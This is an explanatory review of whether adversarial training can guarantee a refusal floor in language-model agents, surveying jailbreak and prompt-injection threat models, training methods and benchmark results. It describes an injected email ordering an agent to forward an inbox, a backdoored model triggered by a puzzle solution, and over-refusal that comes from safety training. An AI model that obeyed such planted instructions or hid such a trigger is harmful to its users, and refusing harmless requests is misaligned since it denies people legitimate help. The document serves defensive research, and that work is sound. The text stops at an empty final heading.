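# Can adversarial training guarantee a minimum refusal rate in language-model agents?

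## What would it mean for an agent to have a guaranteed refusal floor?

A language-model agent is a program built around a large language model, the kind of system that powers chatbots. The model reads a request, calls software tools such as an email client, a database or a web browser, reads what the tools return, and produces its next action. Developers train these models to refuse certain acts, such as writing malware or sending a user's private files to a stranger. But a model that refuses a harmful request in plain wording may still comply if someone rephrases the request or adds an odd string of characters to it.

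Adversarial training is a standard defence in which developers search for inputs that make the model misbehave, then train it to respond safely to them. This makes safe behaviour more likely on similar inputs. Guaranteeing a *refusal floor* requires more. The floor is a number p such that, for every input in a stated set, the model declines the forbidden act with probability at least p. Guaranteeing this is difficult mostly because the set includes inputs nobody has tried yet.

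### Agents, attackers and forbidden acts

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent as a loop that starts with a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and a user task. At each step the model produces some text and, usually, one or more tool calls. The tools return observations, such as a document, an inbox or a web page, which join the context before the model takes its next step. The episode ends at the first step with no tool call. Designers treat the system prompt and the user task as trusted, but they cannot trust the observations, since anyone can write a web page or send an email.

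In a *jailbreak*, the user is the attacker and the task itself is harmful, so the agent only needs to refuse it. In an *indirect prompt injection*, someone else has planted instructions in material the agent reads on the user's behalf. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the week's email, and one message contains an order to forward the entire inbox to an outside address. An agent that stops working altogether prevents the theft but fails to write the summary. For this reason, He and colleagues score each attacked episode twice, once for whether the agent carried out the injected task and once for whether it finished the user's task. The *attack success rate* is the share of test cases in which the attack produces the forbidden behaviour. A floor against injection therefore has to apply to the forbidden act rather than the whole conversation, so that the agent must refuse to forward the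 inbox but should still write the summary.

Refusal is also probabilistic. Language models sample their output, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and compliance the next. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) defines the refusal probability both over the complete response and from any partial response. The second definition matters because a model can almost always refuse when it starts from a blank reply, yet hardly ever refuse once the reply begins with a few compliant words. If the attacker can insert those words, the floor has to hold for replies that begin with them.

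Let r(x) be the probability that the model refuses to perform the forbidden act on a single attempt with input x, where x includes everything the attacker controls. If r(x) = 0.999, an attacker who can make 1,000 independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

A *threat model* states what an attacker may change, know and spend. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat it as part of the defence, since without one a claim of robustness is often either impossible to falsify or trivially false. They advise assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. The attacker in *PIPETTE* has this knowledge and may alter the observations and query the agent repeatedly, but cannot change the system prompt, the user task, the model's weights or the software around it.

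An *adaptive attack* is one designed or revised in response to the particular defence it faces. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) also requires that the attacker start work after the defender has fully specified the defence. Researchers use "adaptive" both for knowing the defence and for refining an attack through repeated tries on the live target, and the strongest attackers do both.

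The threat model specifies the set S of inputs that a floor covers. S might be a list of a thousand prompts, every version of a known request with at most five words changed, or every text that fits in the model's input window. A floor of 0.99 on one set does not guarantee any floor on a larger one.

### Three claims about failure

A developer who says its agent is "99.9% safe" could be making any of three claims. In what follows, f(x) = 1 − r(x) is the probability of failure on input x.

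It could be a claim about an average. Inputs arrive according to some distribution D, perhaps a sample of real traffic or a benchmark, and the mean failure probability is small:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[f(x)] \le \delta$$

It could be a claim about named attacks. The developer takes a particular attack procedure a, applies it to each test input, and finds that the altered inputs rarely succeed:

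$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[f(a(x))] \le \delta$$

Or it could be a floor:

$$f(x) \le 1 - p \quad \text{for every } x \in S$$

The last line no longer contains an average, and the only randomness left is inside f, in the sampling of the model's output. In *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA, Dalrymple (2024) asks for this kind of guarantee, with a limit on the probability of an unsafe outcome that holds under each of an infinite family of starting conditions. At p = 1, the randomness disappears too. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) expresses this case, for computer programs in general, as the statement that for every input and every number of steps there is no violation. A single violation refutes such a statement, but guaranteeing it requires a proof.

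A model's average refusal rate can be much higher than its floor. If a model always refuses 999 of 1,000 equally likely harmful prompts and never refuses the other one, its average refusal rate is 99.9%, but its floor on those prompts is zero. The average fairly describes how often the model will refuse when prompts arrive at random, but the failure rate is 100% when an attacker who has found the one unrefused prompt chooses the input.

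An average failure rate implies a refusal floor only if it is small compared with the probability of the rarest input. If the average failure rate is δ and input x occurs with probability D(x), then f(x) is at most δ/D(x). In the example, δ and D(x) are both 0.001, so the bound is 1, which is uninformative. With an average failure rate of 0.0001 on the same prompts, every f(x) would be at most 0.1 and the floor at least 0.9. This works for a thousand prompts, but across everything a person could type, individual prompts are so improbable that no average failure rate anyone could measure would be low enough to guarantee a floor.

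Researchers who train against attacks usually aim at a quantity between the average and the floor, the *robust risk*:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\max_{x' \in A(x)} f(x')\Big]$$

Here A(x) is the set of changes the attacker may make to request x. Akhondzadeh and colleagues give this as the general objective of robust training for language models. It takes the worst case over rewordings of each request and then averages over requests, and that order matters. An extended version of the example has 1,000 requests with 100 wordings each. One agent fails on a single wording of every request. Another fails on all 100 wordings of ten requests and on nothing else. Each agent fails on 1,000 of the 100,000 prompts, an average of 1%. The first agent's robust risk is 100%, because an attacker can always reach the wording that fails. The second agent's robust risk is 1%, but both agents have a floor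 of zero.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) ranked these quantities for image classifiers in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. The loss under a named attack is at most the robust risk, because the attack may miss the worst change, and the robust risk is at most the worst case over all inputs. A low value for one therefore doesn't guarantee a low value for the next. A low robust risk is an achievement, and it may be the figure that matters for a product that faces many small-time attackers, but the model can still fail every time on some requests.

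### Asymptotic and absolute robustness

A separate question is whether the bound holds now. *Absolute robustness* means that the present model has a stated numerical bound on failure that holds for every input in a stated set. *Asymptotic robustness* means that failure falls towards a limit as training data or compute grows, with no bound given for the present model. This pair of terms is not standard, though the literature contains concepts related to each.

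A theoretical result can fail to give a numerical bound because a single constant is unknown. Suppose theory shows that failure shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. Without the constant of proportionality, the developer can't calculate a bound for a model trained on a million examples. If the constant is 2, failure is at most 0.002, and the developer can publish that figure, though it could be either an average or a worst case. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) draws a similar distinction between verification methods, although it considers increasing amounts of checking rather than training. Some methods would cover every possible input if they ran forever. Others come with a formula for how much they have covered after a finite time, and the paper counts a guarantee as strong only if it reaches at least that level.

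The alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute uses "asymptotic guarantees" in a third way. In its research agenda, the team defines them as proofs that a training process will meet some specification if it has enough resources (good enough human data, enough training time, and a large enough network). Such a proof covers only the end point of training, so separate evidence is needed that the actual process got there.

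*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out a safety argument based on training in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a human judges. The hope is that honesty is the winning strategy. The argument requires that training has come close to an equilibrium of this game, that equilibrium play contains mistakes in no more than a small fraction of cases, that continued training keeps the error rate below some ε during deployment, and that an error rate of ε does no unacceptable harm in that setting. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind.

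This is more ambitious than asymptotic robustness because it aims to give an error rate for a deployed system. It is not a refusal floor, though, because ε is an average over cases and the sketch covers only settings where a few mistakes are tolerable. UK AISI's agenda acknowledges that standard learning theory treats failures as scattered at random according to the data distribution, whereas in the worst case a capable model would choose where they occur. A refusal floor has the same problem, except that an outside attacker chooses where the failures occur.

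### What attacks and certificates establish

The true floor of a model on S is the lowest value of r(x) for any x in S. Nobody can observe it directly when S is large, but evidence can bound it from above or below.

A successful attack puts an upper bound on the floor. If a tester finds an input on which the model refuses 30% of the time, the floor is at most 0.3. Estimating that rate takes repeated sampling, since one compliant answer shows only that r(x) is below 1 on that input. A *certificate*, a proof that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set, puts a lower bound on the floor. A failed attack provides neither bound, because the model may refuse less often on inputs in S that the tester didn't try. Goodfellow and Papernot make the same point in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*. A tester who finds n failing inputs knows that at least n exist,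 but security requires an upper bound on how many exist.

Image-recognition research shows how misleading a failed attack can be. Uesato and colleagues used a stronger attack on a defence that had kept 75% accuracy on slightly altered photographs in its original evaluation, and its accuracy fell to zero. The defence had made the bad inputs difficult for the earlier attack to find but had not removed them. An adversarially trained classifier in the same comparison showed no similar collapse from its 47% accuracy, which is evidence that the training helped, but 47% is still only an upper limit on its robustness.

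Carlini and colleagues argue that when a powerful adversary tries hard to break a system and fails, this is strong evidence that the system will not misbehave by accident. That seems right, but the strength of the evidence depends on how capable the adversary is, and failed attacks do not establish a minimum refusal rate that holds for every input.

Certificates exist for language models on very small sets of prompts. *BEAVER* (2025) presents a program that explores the possible responses to one prompt and computes sound lower and upper bounds on the probability that the response satisfies a chosen property. The bounds tighten as the program runs and are valid whenever it stops. If the property is "does not perform the forbidden act" and a program can check it, the lower bound is a refusal floor for a set of one prompt.

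That result is in tension with a claim by Moon and Varshney (2026) in *Containment Verification*. They rank guarantees as empirical (covering the inputs somebody tested), distributional (covering a stipulated distribution of inputs) and universal. They say no method acting on the model itself reaches the universal level, because each depends on some property of learned behaviour. A sound computation over the model's outputs for a single prompt needs no such assumption. Their claim is far more plausible when the guarantee must cover every input a user or web page might supply, and they look for universal guarantees in the software between the model and the outside world.

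### The model that refuses everything

A model that refuses every request trivially has a perfect refusal floor, because r(x) = 1 on every input under any threat model. A refusal floor is therefore meaningful only alongside a statement of how much legitimate work the agent does.

Adversarial training can push a model partway towards this useless solution. *CHASE* (2026) reports results for an adversarially trained model on XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless prompts resembling harmful ones. The model complied with more than 60% of prompts in the factual categories, but refused more than 70% of prompts that used figurative language, asked about the privacy of fictional characters, or set a safe question inside a game or story. Akhondzadeh and colleagues also report that their own method still causes some refusals of harmless requests, even though it includes a term designed to limit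 them.

He et al. measure an agent's *benign utility*, the share of tasks it completes when nobody is attacking, and its *utility under attack*, the share of user tasks it completes when the material it reads contains an injection. A usable claim would then be that, for every input the threat model admits, the agent declines the forbidden act with probability at least p, and that it completes at least a share u of its clean tasks. An average is usually good enough for u, since nobody is searching the clean tasks for a harmless request that the agent will fail. An average is harder to justify for utility under attack. He et al. warn that agents trained on a single score for the whole episode can learn to abort whenever the material looks suspicious, and an attacker who only wants to stop the work can then do so by planting something suspicious.

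## How does adversarial training affect inputs the model has not seen?

Adversarial training aims to lower the robust risk, the average over requests of the worst failure within an allowed set of changes. Nobody can calculate that quantity exactly for a language model, so developers minimise a stand-in for it:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{x' \in A(x_i)} L_\theta(x')$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x₁ to xₙ are the training prompts, and A(xᵢ) is the set of allowed changes to prompt i. The loss L is high when the model is likely to comply. Researchers call this expression the *min-max objective* because an attacker maximises the loss while the developer minimises it.

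Adversarial training uses a finite list of prompts in place of the whole distribution of requests. It also replaces the failure probability with a loss that training can reduce in small steps. In practice, a limited search looks for the changes that most increase this loss, and it may miss the worst ones. A model can therefore reach a low training loss and still fail on requests missing from the list, or on changes the search didn't find.

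### One training step

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of adversarial training that later methods build on. Each training example consists of a harmful request x, a harmful answer ŷ and a refusal y, which in the paper's experiments was always the same short apology.

The step begins with a search for small changes to the request that make ŷ more probable. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector called its *embedding*. The search adds a small vector to each embedding in the request. It then calculates the gradient, the direction in which a further small change would most increase the probability of ŷ, adjusts the added vectors slightly in that direction, and repeats. Xhonneux and colleagues used ten such adjustments and limited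 the change to between 5% and 10% of an average embedding's length.

The result is a damaged prompt x′, on which the algorithm computes the loss:

$$L_\theta(x') = \log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x') - \log p_\theta(y \mid x')$$

The loss falls when the harmful answer becomes less likely or the refusal becomes more likely. The algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, then searches again using the adjusted model, because the change found in the previous search may no longer work.

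The refusal term directly affects the refusal probability r(x′). If the model's entire reply is the refusal y with probability 0.99, then r(x′) is at least 0.99. The other term is less informative, because it makes one harmful answer unlikely and the model could write many others. Both terms concern only the input x′.

A model could easily minimise this loss by refusing everything. To prevent this, developers also train it on ordinary requests paired with helpful answers, using a second loss that rises when the model becomes less likely to give those answers. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, the developers of an earlier method found they needed this second loss to stop their model from refusing every prompt. A common alternative is to penalise any difference between the trained and original models' output probabilities on ordinary requests.

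### Changing text, embeddings or activations

The most direct approach is to run a jailbreak attack that changes the text of a request, then train the model on the results. The attack is often a search for a string of tokens to add to the end of the request. An attacker could actually type these inputs, which makes them useful for training, but finding them is slow. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ strings of ten tokens, and the search can't move between them in small, continuous steps. Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2, a text-based method from the same year as their own, needed about 128 times as much computation as theirs for each adversarial example and 299 times as much for the whole training run.

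Training on one text affects a model's responses to other texts because the same weights process them all. If two jailbreaks work for the same internal reason, training against one should help against the other. *CHASE* tested this with an attacker model that learned to reword harmful requests by trial and error, without any jailbreak templates to copy. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters then trained to refuse the reworded requests. On five types of attack absent from its training, the average harm score of its answers fell by 43.2%. An otherwise identical model trained on a single family of attacks generalised less well. Against an attacker model that revises its prompt after each refusal, the harm score fell by only 20% to 28%. On translated requests from one of the two benchmarks, the score stayed low but rose from 0.040 to 0.115, which *CHASE* attributes to training slightly weakening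 the model's existing safety behaviour in other languages.

Changing embeddings is much faster, but it is less obvious why it should help against text, since most altered embeddings correspond to no text. If the model refused everywhere within a certain distance of a request's embeddings, it would also refuse any other request whose embeddings lay within that distance, but this would cover very few requests. A change of 5% to 10% of an embedding's length may not reach the embedding of any other token. The altered prompt also has the same number of tokens as the original, so a request with an extra string on the end is not covered at any distance.

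Yet the training carries over to text. Xhonneux and colleagues applied it to four models and found large improvements against three types of text attack, although limited resources restricted them to 40 test behaviours. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) offers a partial explanation. Fu and Wang studied a simplified network that solves regression problems from examples placed in its input. They proved an upper bound on its error under attack that falls as the embedding changes used in training get larger. They say this clearly explains the effect in language models, which seems too strong given how much simpler the network is. But a penalty they derived from the analysis improved the balance between robustness and usefulness in six real models.

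*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a later embedding method that gives more weight to the training examples on which the attack does the most damage. This moves the outer average partway towards a worst case, but the examples given more weight still come from the training set.

*Latent adversarial training* makes the change deeper inside the network, to the *activations*, the vectors that each layer passes to the next. Differently worded requests may produce similar activations in the layers that determine whether the model refuses. If so, training against one change to the activations could have the same effect as training against many changes of wording. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) gives this some support, reporting that six types of jailbreak all weakened the same internal refusal signal,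 by up to 83%. *Circuit breakers*, another method from 2024, also act on activations, training the model so that those leading to a harmful answer lead to nonsense instead.

### What counts as a similar input?

All these methods start from a list of requests and train on changes near them, so which unseen inputs they cover depends on how they define "near". *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) notes that simple changes, such as putting a request into the past tense or translating it into a language with little text online, can get past a model's safety training. A person would say the request is still the same, but a translation may share no tokens with the original, and even a change of tense replaces some tokens. By contrast, shifting every embedding by 5% is a tiny change to the model's input but has no meaning to a person.

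In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 could answer ordinary rewordings of a request it had refused, even when nobody had designed them as jailbreaks. They measured similarity as the distance between whole sentences in a separate embedding model. This is closer to a person's idea of similarity, though they warn that an attacker could construct sentences that are close by this measure but differ in meaning.

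Hu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of dangerous prompt. *Model-specific* prompts, such as odd strings found by gradient search, exploit the quirks of one network and usually fail on others. *Data-specific* prompts are natural text that would plausibly come before a harmful answer in ordinary writing. They tend to work on many models because the models have learned from much of the same text. Hu and colleagues argue that researchers have concentrated on finding the worst change to each training prompt and neglected the list of prompts itself, which is too short and too uniform to represent the ways people phrase things.

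### Training on a wider range of prompts

Their remedy, *distributional adversarial training*, generates new prompts by working backwards from harmful answers. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it is poorly suited to guessing which prompt came before an answer, but a *diffusion language model* can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. For each harmful behaviour in a training set, Hu and colleagues gave such a model a harmful answer and had it fill in the missing prompt 1,000 times. They tested these prompts on the model they wanted to protect and kept the 16 per behaviour that drew the most harmful answers, or 1,600 in all. They then trained the model on those prompts with the embedding search described above, using a penalty on ordinary requests to preserve usefulness.

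They applied this to Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, two models that already had ordinary safety training, and compared it with four earlier methods. The test used 100 behaviours from a different benchmark and five types of attack:

- a gradient search for a suffix
- rewriting by an attacker model
- 1,000 randomly garbled copies of the request
- 1,000 repeated samples from the unchanged request
- about 1,000 prompts from the diffusion model

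An automated judge scored every answer. A behaviour counted as broken if any attack produced an answer that scored above a fixed harm threshold. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, followed by the compliance rate on XSTest, which tests for needless refusals.

| Model and training | Suffix search | Rewriting | Garbled copies | Repeated samples | Diffusion prompts | Any attack | XSTest compliance |
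|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama3-8B**, no adversarial training | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Embedding changes | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Activation changes | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 13 | 92 | 94 | 67.2 |
| Embedding and text changes | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
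| Diffusion prompts and embedding changes | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |
| **Qwen2.5-14B**, no adversarial training | 92 | 45 | 98 | 27 | 99 | 100 | 74.8 |
| Embedding changes | 9 | 14 | 11 | 0 | 92 | 93 | 54.4 |
| Embedding and text changes | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 75 | 38.8 |
| Diffusion prompts and embedding changes | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 14 | 18 | 46.4 |

The table provides strong evidence that adversarial training changes how a model responds to inputs it has not seen. Training Llama3-8B on embedding changes alone reduced the success rate of garbled copies from 99% to zero, although the training contained no garbled text. Natural prompts from the diffusion model still succeeded against the trained model on 88 of the 100 behaviours.

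With the new method, 36% of behaviours on Llama3-8B were broken by at least one attack, compared with 77% to 94% for the earlier methods. On Qwen2.5-14B, it was 18%, compared with 75% and 93%. Almost all of this advantage comes from the diffusion attack, which generates its prompts in the same way as the new method's training set. For the new method, that attack therefore tests new behaviours but not a new kind of prompt. Without it, the method that combines embedding and text changes would have between 4 and 10 broken behaviours on Llama3-8B, and the new method between 8 and 18, depending on how many of the same behaviours the other four attacks broke. On Qwen2.5-14B, the ranges would be 5 to 7 and 5 to 8, respectively. The new training protected against the diffusion attack much better than the other methods did, without much loss elsewhere, but the results do not demonstrate better protection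 against types of attack outside its training.

The model trained on diffusion prompts without the embedding search resisted other diffusion prompts well. They broke it 23% of the time, but garbled copies broke it 88% of the time. Training on varied wording evidently protects against varied wording, while the embedding search protects against garbling, and neither substituted for the other in this experiment.

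Hu and colleagues also varied the number of generated prompts per behaviour. Increasing it from 1 to 16 reduced the success rate of the diffusion attack on Llama3-8B from 54% to 22%, which they present as support for a theorem relating the quality of the generated prompts to the robust risk. Their main table, however, gives 32% for the same attack with 16 prompts. They do not explain the difference, but XSTest compliance was around 40% in this experiment and 46.4% in the table, so part of the reason may be that the model in this experiment was more inclined to refuse.

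The choice of prompts mattered more than their number. Training on the 16 generated prompts that were least effective against the original model left it resistant on only 39% of behaviours, compared with 46% for a single effective prompt per behaviour and 78% for 16 effective ones. Extra training data therefore helps with unseen inputs mainly when it resembles the prompts that cause failures, which is a problem for a developer who doesn't yet know what those prompts look like.

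The models became considerably less helpful. Compliance on XSTest fell from 66.0% to 46.4% on Llama3-8B and from 74.8% to 46.4% on Qwen2.5-14B. Training on embedding changes alone lowered compliance by the same amount on Llama3-8B, so the wider range of prompts caused no further drop there. On Qwen2.5-14B, the wider range lowered compliance by a further eight percentage points. Circuit breakers appear not to reduce compliance, but their training data included XSTest. Scores on general-knowledge and science questions changed by at most about five points. When Hu and colleagues tuned their method to keep compliance close to the original level, its resistance to diffusion prompts fell to about that of the earlier methods.

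XSTest concentrates on prompts that look harmful, so it overstates how often a model would refuse ordinary requests. The *CHASE* model refused many XSTest prompts but none of 100 everyday requests. Its over-refusal on XSTest still reflects the same carry-over to new inputs. Training made the model more likely to refuse inputs that resemble the harmful examples, and some of those inputs are harmless.

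### Do larger models generalise better?

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) studied how these effects change with model size. Most of their models were classifiers, which answer yes-or-no questions such as whether an email is spam. Using classifiers made it easy to judge whether an attack succeeded and let them test models from 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters.

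Without safety training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On the spam task, one model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than another with 124 million. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) also found no relationship between size and vulnerability to attack across seven chat models of 3 to 14 billion parameters from five developers. Those models differ in how their developers trained them, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

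Adversarial training clearly reduced attack success at every model size. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model to produce 200 new examples, added them to a growing collection, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from that collection and from clean data. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and to below 5% with further rounds. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given attack success rate, but more computation overall because each round takes more computation in a larger model.

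They then measured how far this robustness extended by changing the attack in stages. The training attack added a string of tokens to the end of the text. Models of every size also resisted an attack that chose the string by a weaker method. When the attacker inserted the string 90% of the way through the text, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the string came at the start, no model reliably kept its robustness. This last test took a lot of compute and they ran it only once, so it deserves less weight than the others. Even so, it shows how narrow the learned protection can be, since a person would hardly distinguish between nonsense at the start of an email and nonsense at the end.

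Attack success also rose smoothly with the computation spent on the attack, including against trained models, so a rate below 5% applies only to a particular attack budget. At every model size, when the computation for adversarial training doubled, the attacker needed less than twice as much to maintain a 2% success rate, so the attacker gained if both sides doubled their computation. This advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that it could eventually shift to the defender if the trend continues. That projection extrapolates from models far smaller than current frontier systems. It also concerns how much computation an attack needs, so even if it holds, an attacker with enough computation would still succeed.

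### Several refusal pathways

Coalson and Hong propose changing how models produce refusals internally. They start from evidence that refusal in many models depends heavily on one direction in the activations. Researchers estimate this direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful prompts that the model refuses. Removing the direction from every activation makes several of the tested models comply with most harmful requests. Coalson and Hong call such a model *fail-open*, since the failure of one component leaves it unsafe. In a *fail-closed* model, other components would still produce the refusal if one failed.

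Their training builds up the spare components one at a time. It finds a direction whose removal disables refusal, blocks that direction, and trains the model to refuse without it. Next it finds the direction on which the retrained model relies, blocks both, and trains again. After k rounds the operation on an activation h is

$$h \mapsto h - Q_k Q_k^{\top} h$$

where the columns of Qₖ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the k directions found so far. The blocking applies only during training on harmful prompts. On harmless ones a penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour. The finished model runs without any blocking, so all its refusal pathways are available.

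After ten rounds on Llama3-8B, removing all ten directions raised compliance with harmful requests only from 0% to 1%. In a variant that blocked just the latest direction in each round, the same removal raised compliance to 97%. The full method therefore trained the model to refuse even without the known directions. The cause of those refusals is less certain, because the last five directions were barely active on any prompt. Coalson and Hong suspect that the model had found other mechanisms that their linear analysis misses.

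Across five models and six types of attack, attacks on the fail-closed models succeeded 1.6% of the time on average, compared with 4.5% for embedding-based training and 2.1% for latent adversarial training. The difference from latent training was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.051). On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma2 model, however, an attack that reverses word order succeeded 21.5% of the time, but never against latent training. The fail-closed models complied with more harmless requests, 88.5% on average compared with 77.6%, although their training included some XSTest prompts and the test used others from the same benchmark.

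Extra pathways help less when they fail on the same inputs. Suppose a model has three pathways and each fails on 10% of inputs. If the failures are unrelated, all three fail together on 0.1% of inputs, but if they coincide, the figure is still 10%. The directions in this method are geometrically independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others, but they could still fail on the same inputs. On Llama3-8B, the jailbreaks weakened the first five directions at the same time, by between 10% and 58%, though no attack suppressed all of them completely. An attacker could search for an input that does, and none of the six attacks targeted the refusal directions themselves.

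## Why do training examples alone not establish a floor?

After adversarial training, a developer has a list of inputs on which the model now refuses, and some evidence that it refuses more often on other inputs too. A refusal floor covers every input in the set S. The list supports a floor only if something links the inputs on it to the rest of S, and the examples themselves do not supply that link. The argument goes like this:

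1. Let T be the finite set of inputs on which the developer trained the model. Suppose that S contains inputs outside T, and call one of them x*.
2. Imagine a sound model that refuses with probability 0.999 on every input in S, and a flawed model that behaves in exactly the same way except on x*, where it always complies.
3. The two models give the same responses to every input in T with the same probabilities. They have the same training loss, and no study of their behaviour on T can reveal which of them the training produced.
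4. The sound model has a floor of 0.999 and the flawed model has a floor of zero, so the behaviour on T is compatible with both.
5. A search for further failures adds inputs to T. Unless the search covers all of S, some input remains on which another flawed model could differ from the sound one.
6. Behaviour on the training inputs therefore establishes no floor above zero on S.

A developer can establish a floor when S is small enough to check in full. If S is a list of a thousand prompts, the developer can calculate the probability of a standard refusal for each one, and the lowest is a floor. But a billion training prompts would cover only about one in 10³⁶ of the possible ten-token strings.

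The average training loss is even weaker evidence, because it can be low when the model almost never refuses one of the inputs in T. Suppose the loss on each example is −ln r(x), which is zero when the model always refuses and rises as refusal becomes less likely. With 10,000 examples and an average loss of 0.001, the total loss is 10. A single example could account for all of it, in which case the model would refuse that example with probability e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.005%. To guarantee a floor of 0.99 on T from the average alone, the developer would need an average loss of about 0.000001. Checking each training example separately is easier, but inputs outside T would still be unchecked.

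Training is more likely to produce some of the models that fit the examples than others. The carry-over from altered embeddings to garbled text is good evidence that the sound model is more likely than the flawed one, at least for inputs of the kinds tested. Deriving a bound from that evidence still requires an assumption about how behaviour on some inputs constrains behaviour on others.

### Christiano's worst-case problem

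In episode 17 of the podcast AXRP (2022), the researcher Daniel Ziegler credits Paul Christiano with dividing AI alignment into two problems: judging a system's outputs when good and bad ones are hard to tell apart, and avoiding rare catastrophes. Christiano thought an average-case guarantee on the training distribution was insufficient for systems that could quickly do irreversible damage.

In *Learning with catastrophes*, Christiano imagined an oracle that can label any sequence of observations and actions as catastrophic or not. With unlimited computation and oracle access, a developer could search every possible environment, train the agent out of any catastrophic behaviour, and repeat until none remained. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, called this a very strong form of adversarial training when he summarised several of Christiano's posts in the Alignment Newsletter in January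 2019. This procedure would establish a floor because the search would check everything in S.

Real searches for failures are incomplete. In *Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance*, first posted in 2018, Christiano gave the example of a search that takes 2ᴺ seconds to find the Nth failure. The 20th failure would take about 12 days, the 25th just over a year, and the 35th about 1,100 years. He expected training to miss many kinds of failure that would occur in the world, because the world is far more complex than any training procedure.

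A failure can also be hard to find when its cause is simple. *low vs high stakes alignment*, a set of personal notes on Christiano's ideas, gives the example of a model with a hidden rule that makes it behave catastrophically if the input contains the solution to a certain logic puzzle. Solving the puzzle means assigning true or false to many variables so that a long formula comes out true. Checking a proposed solution is quick, but finding one could take longer than any search a developer could run. The model would pass every test until someone who already had the solution typed it in. Refusals on training examples therefore cannot rule out such a rule, though the example does not show that ordinary training produces one.

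Christiano's proposed remedy was *relaxed adversarial training*, in which the adversary no longer has to produce a working input. It succeeds if it finds a "pseudo-input" on which the model would behave badly, which could be a description such as "any text containing a solution to this puzzle". *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a post that develops the method, adopts Christiano's two-part standard that the model should always behave acceptably and should earn a high reward on average. A refusal floor combined with an average target for useful work has the same form. The relaxation makes the adversary's task easier, but a developer would still need a reason to believe that the adversary had described every bad case.

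Christiano was more hopeful about "malign" failures, in which a model applies its intelligence to the wrong goal. He reasoned that a model can be intelligent only in ways it exercised during training, so a malign failure must use parts of the model that are active on training data. Researchers who understood those parts might detect the failure there. Knowing how the model works would add to the evidence from its behavior, but it seems less helpful for refusal. A model that forwards an inbox to a thief uses the same skills as one that forwards an email for its owner, so finding those skills in use during training would not reveal which inputs lead to the theft. Christiano also warned that repeatedly training against failures researchers can understand might leave only failures they can't understand.

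ARC, an alignment research organisation, also wants to use knowledge of a model's internals. It plans to estimate how often the model will cause a catastrophe, using an estimator that withstands adversarial pressure, and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. Because a frequency is an average, even an accurate estimate would not establish a floor without further argument.

Shah doubted that any technique Christiano had listed could provide a guarantee. He thought adversarial training might remove every failure if the adversary had enough extra information. But he thought it would be "very hard to knowably meet this standard", because the developer would need a strong argument that the search had found every potential problem. On this view, a model could have a floor that nobody can demonstrate.

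He also noticed that no agent can avoid every catastrophe if the oracle judges only outcomes, since some environment could produce the bad outcome whatever the agent does. The problem is solvable only if the environment is limited or the oracle considers the agent's actions. A refusal floor avoids this difficulty because it concerns whether the agent performs the forbidden act. The same harm may still happen in some other way.

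Another of Christiano's proposals, *security amplification*, has a more modest aim. Shah explained in a later issue that it is meant to make failing inputs many times harder to find, so that nobody comes across them in practice. In one version, an agent that breaks a problem into sub-questions writes each sub-question in many wordings and picks one at random. If only one of 100 wordings triggers a failure, the probability of failure falls to 1%. To establish a floor of 0.99, the developer would have to know that no input makes more than one of the 100 wordings trigger a failure.

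In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler and his colleagues tested adversarial training on a small version of the problem of preventing catastrophic failures. They used a classifier to filter a language model's output, counted any injury in the text as a catastrophe, and gave human adversaries a software tool for finding examples the classifier missed. Their stated goal was to improve worst-case performance, which is less than a guarantee.

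### A theorem about hostile prompts

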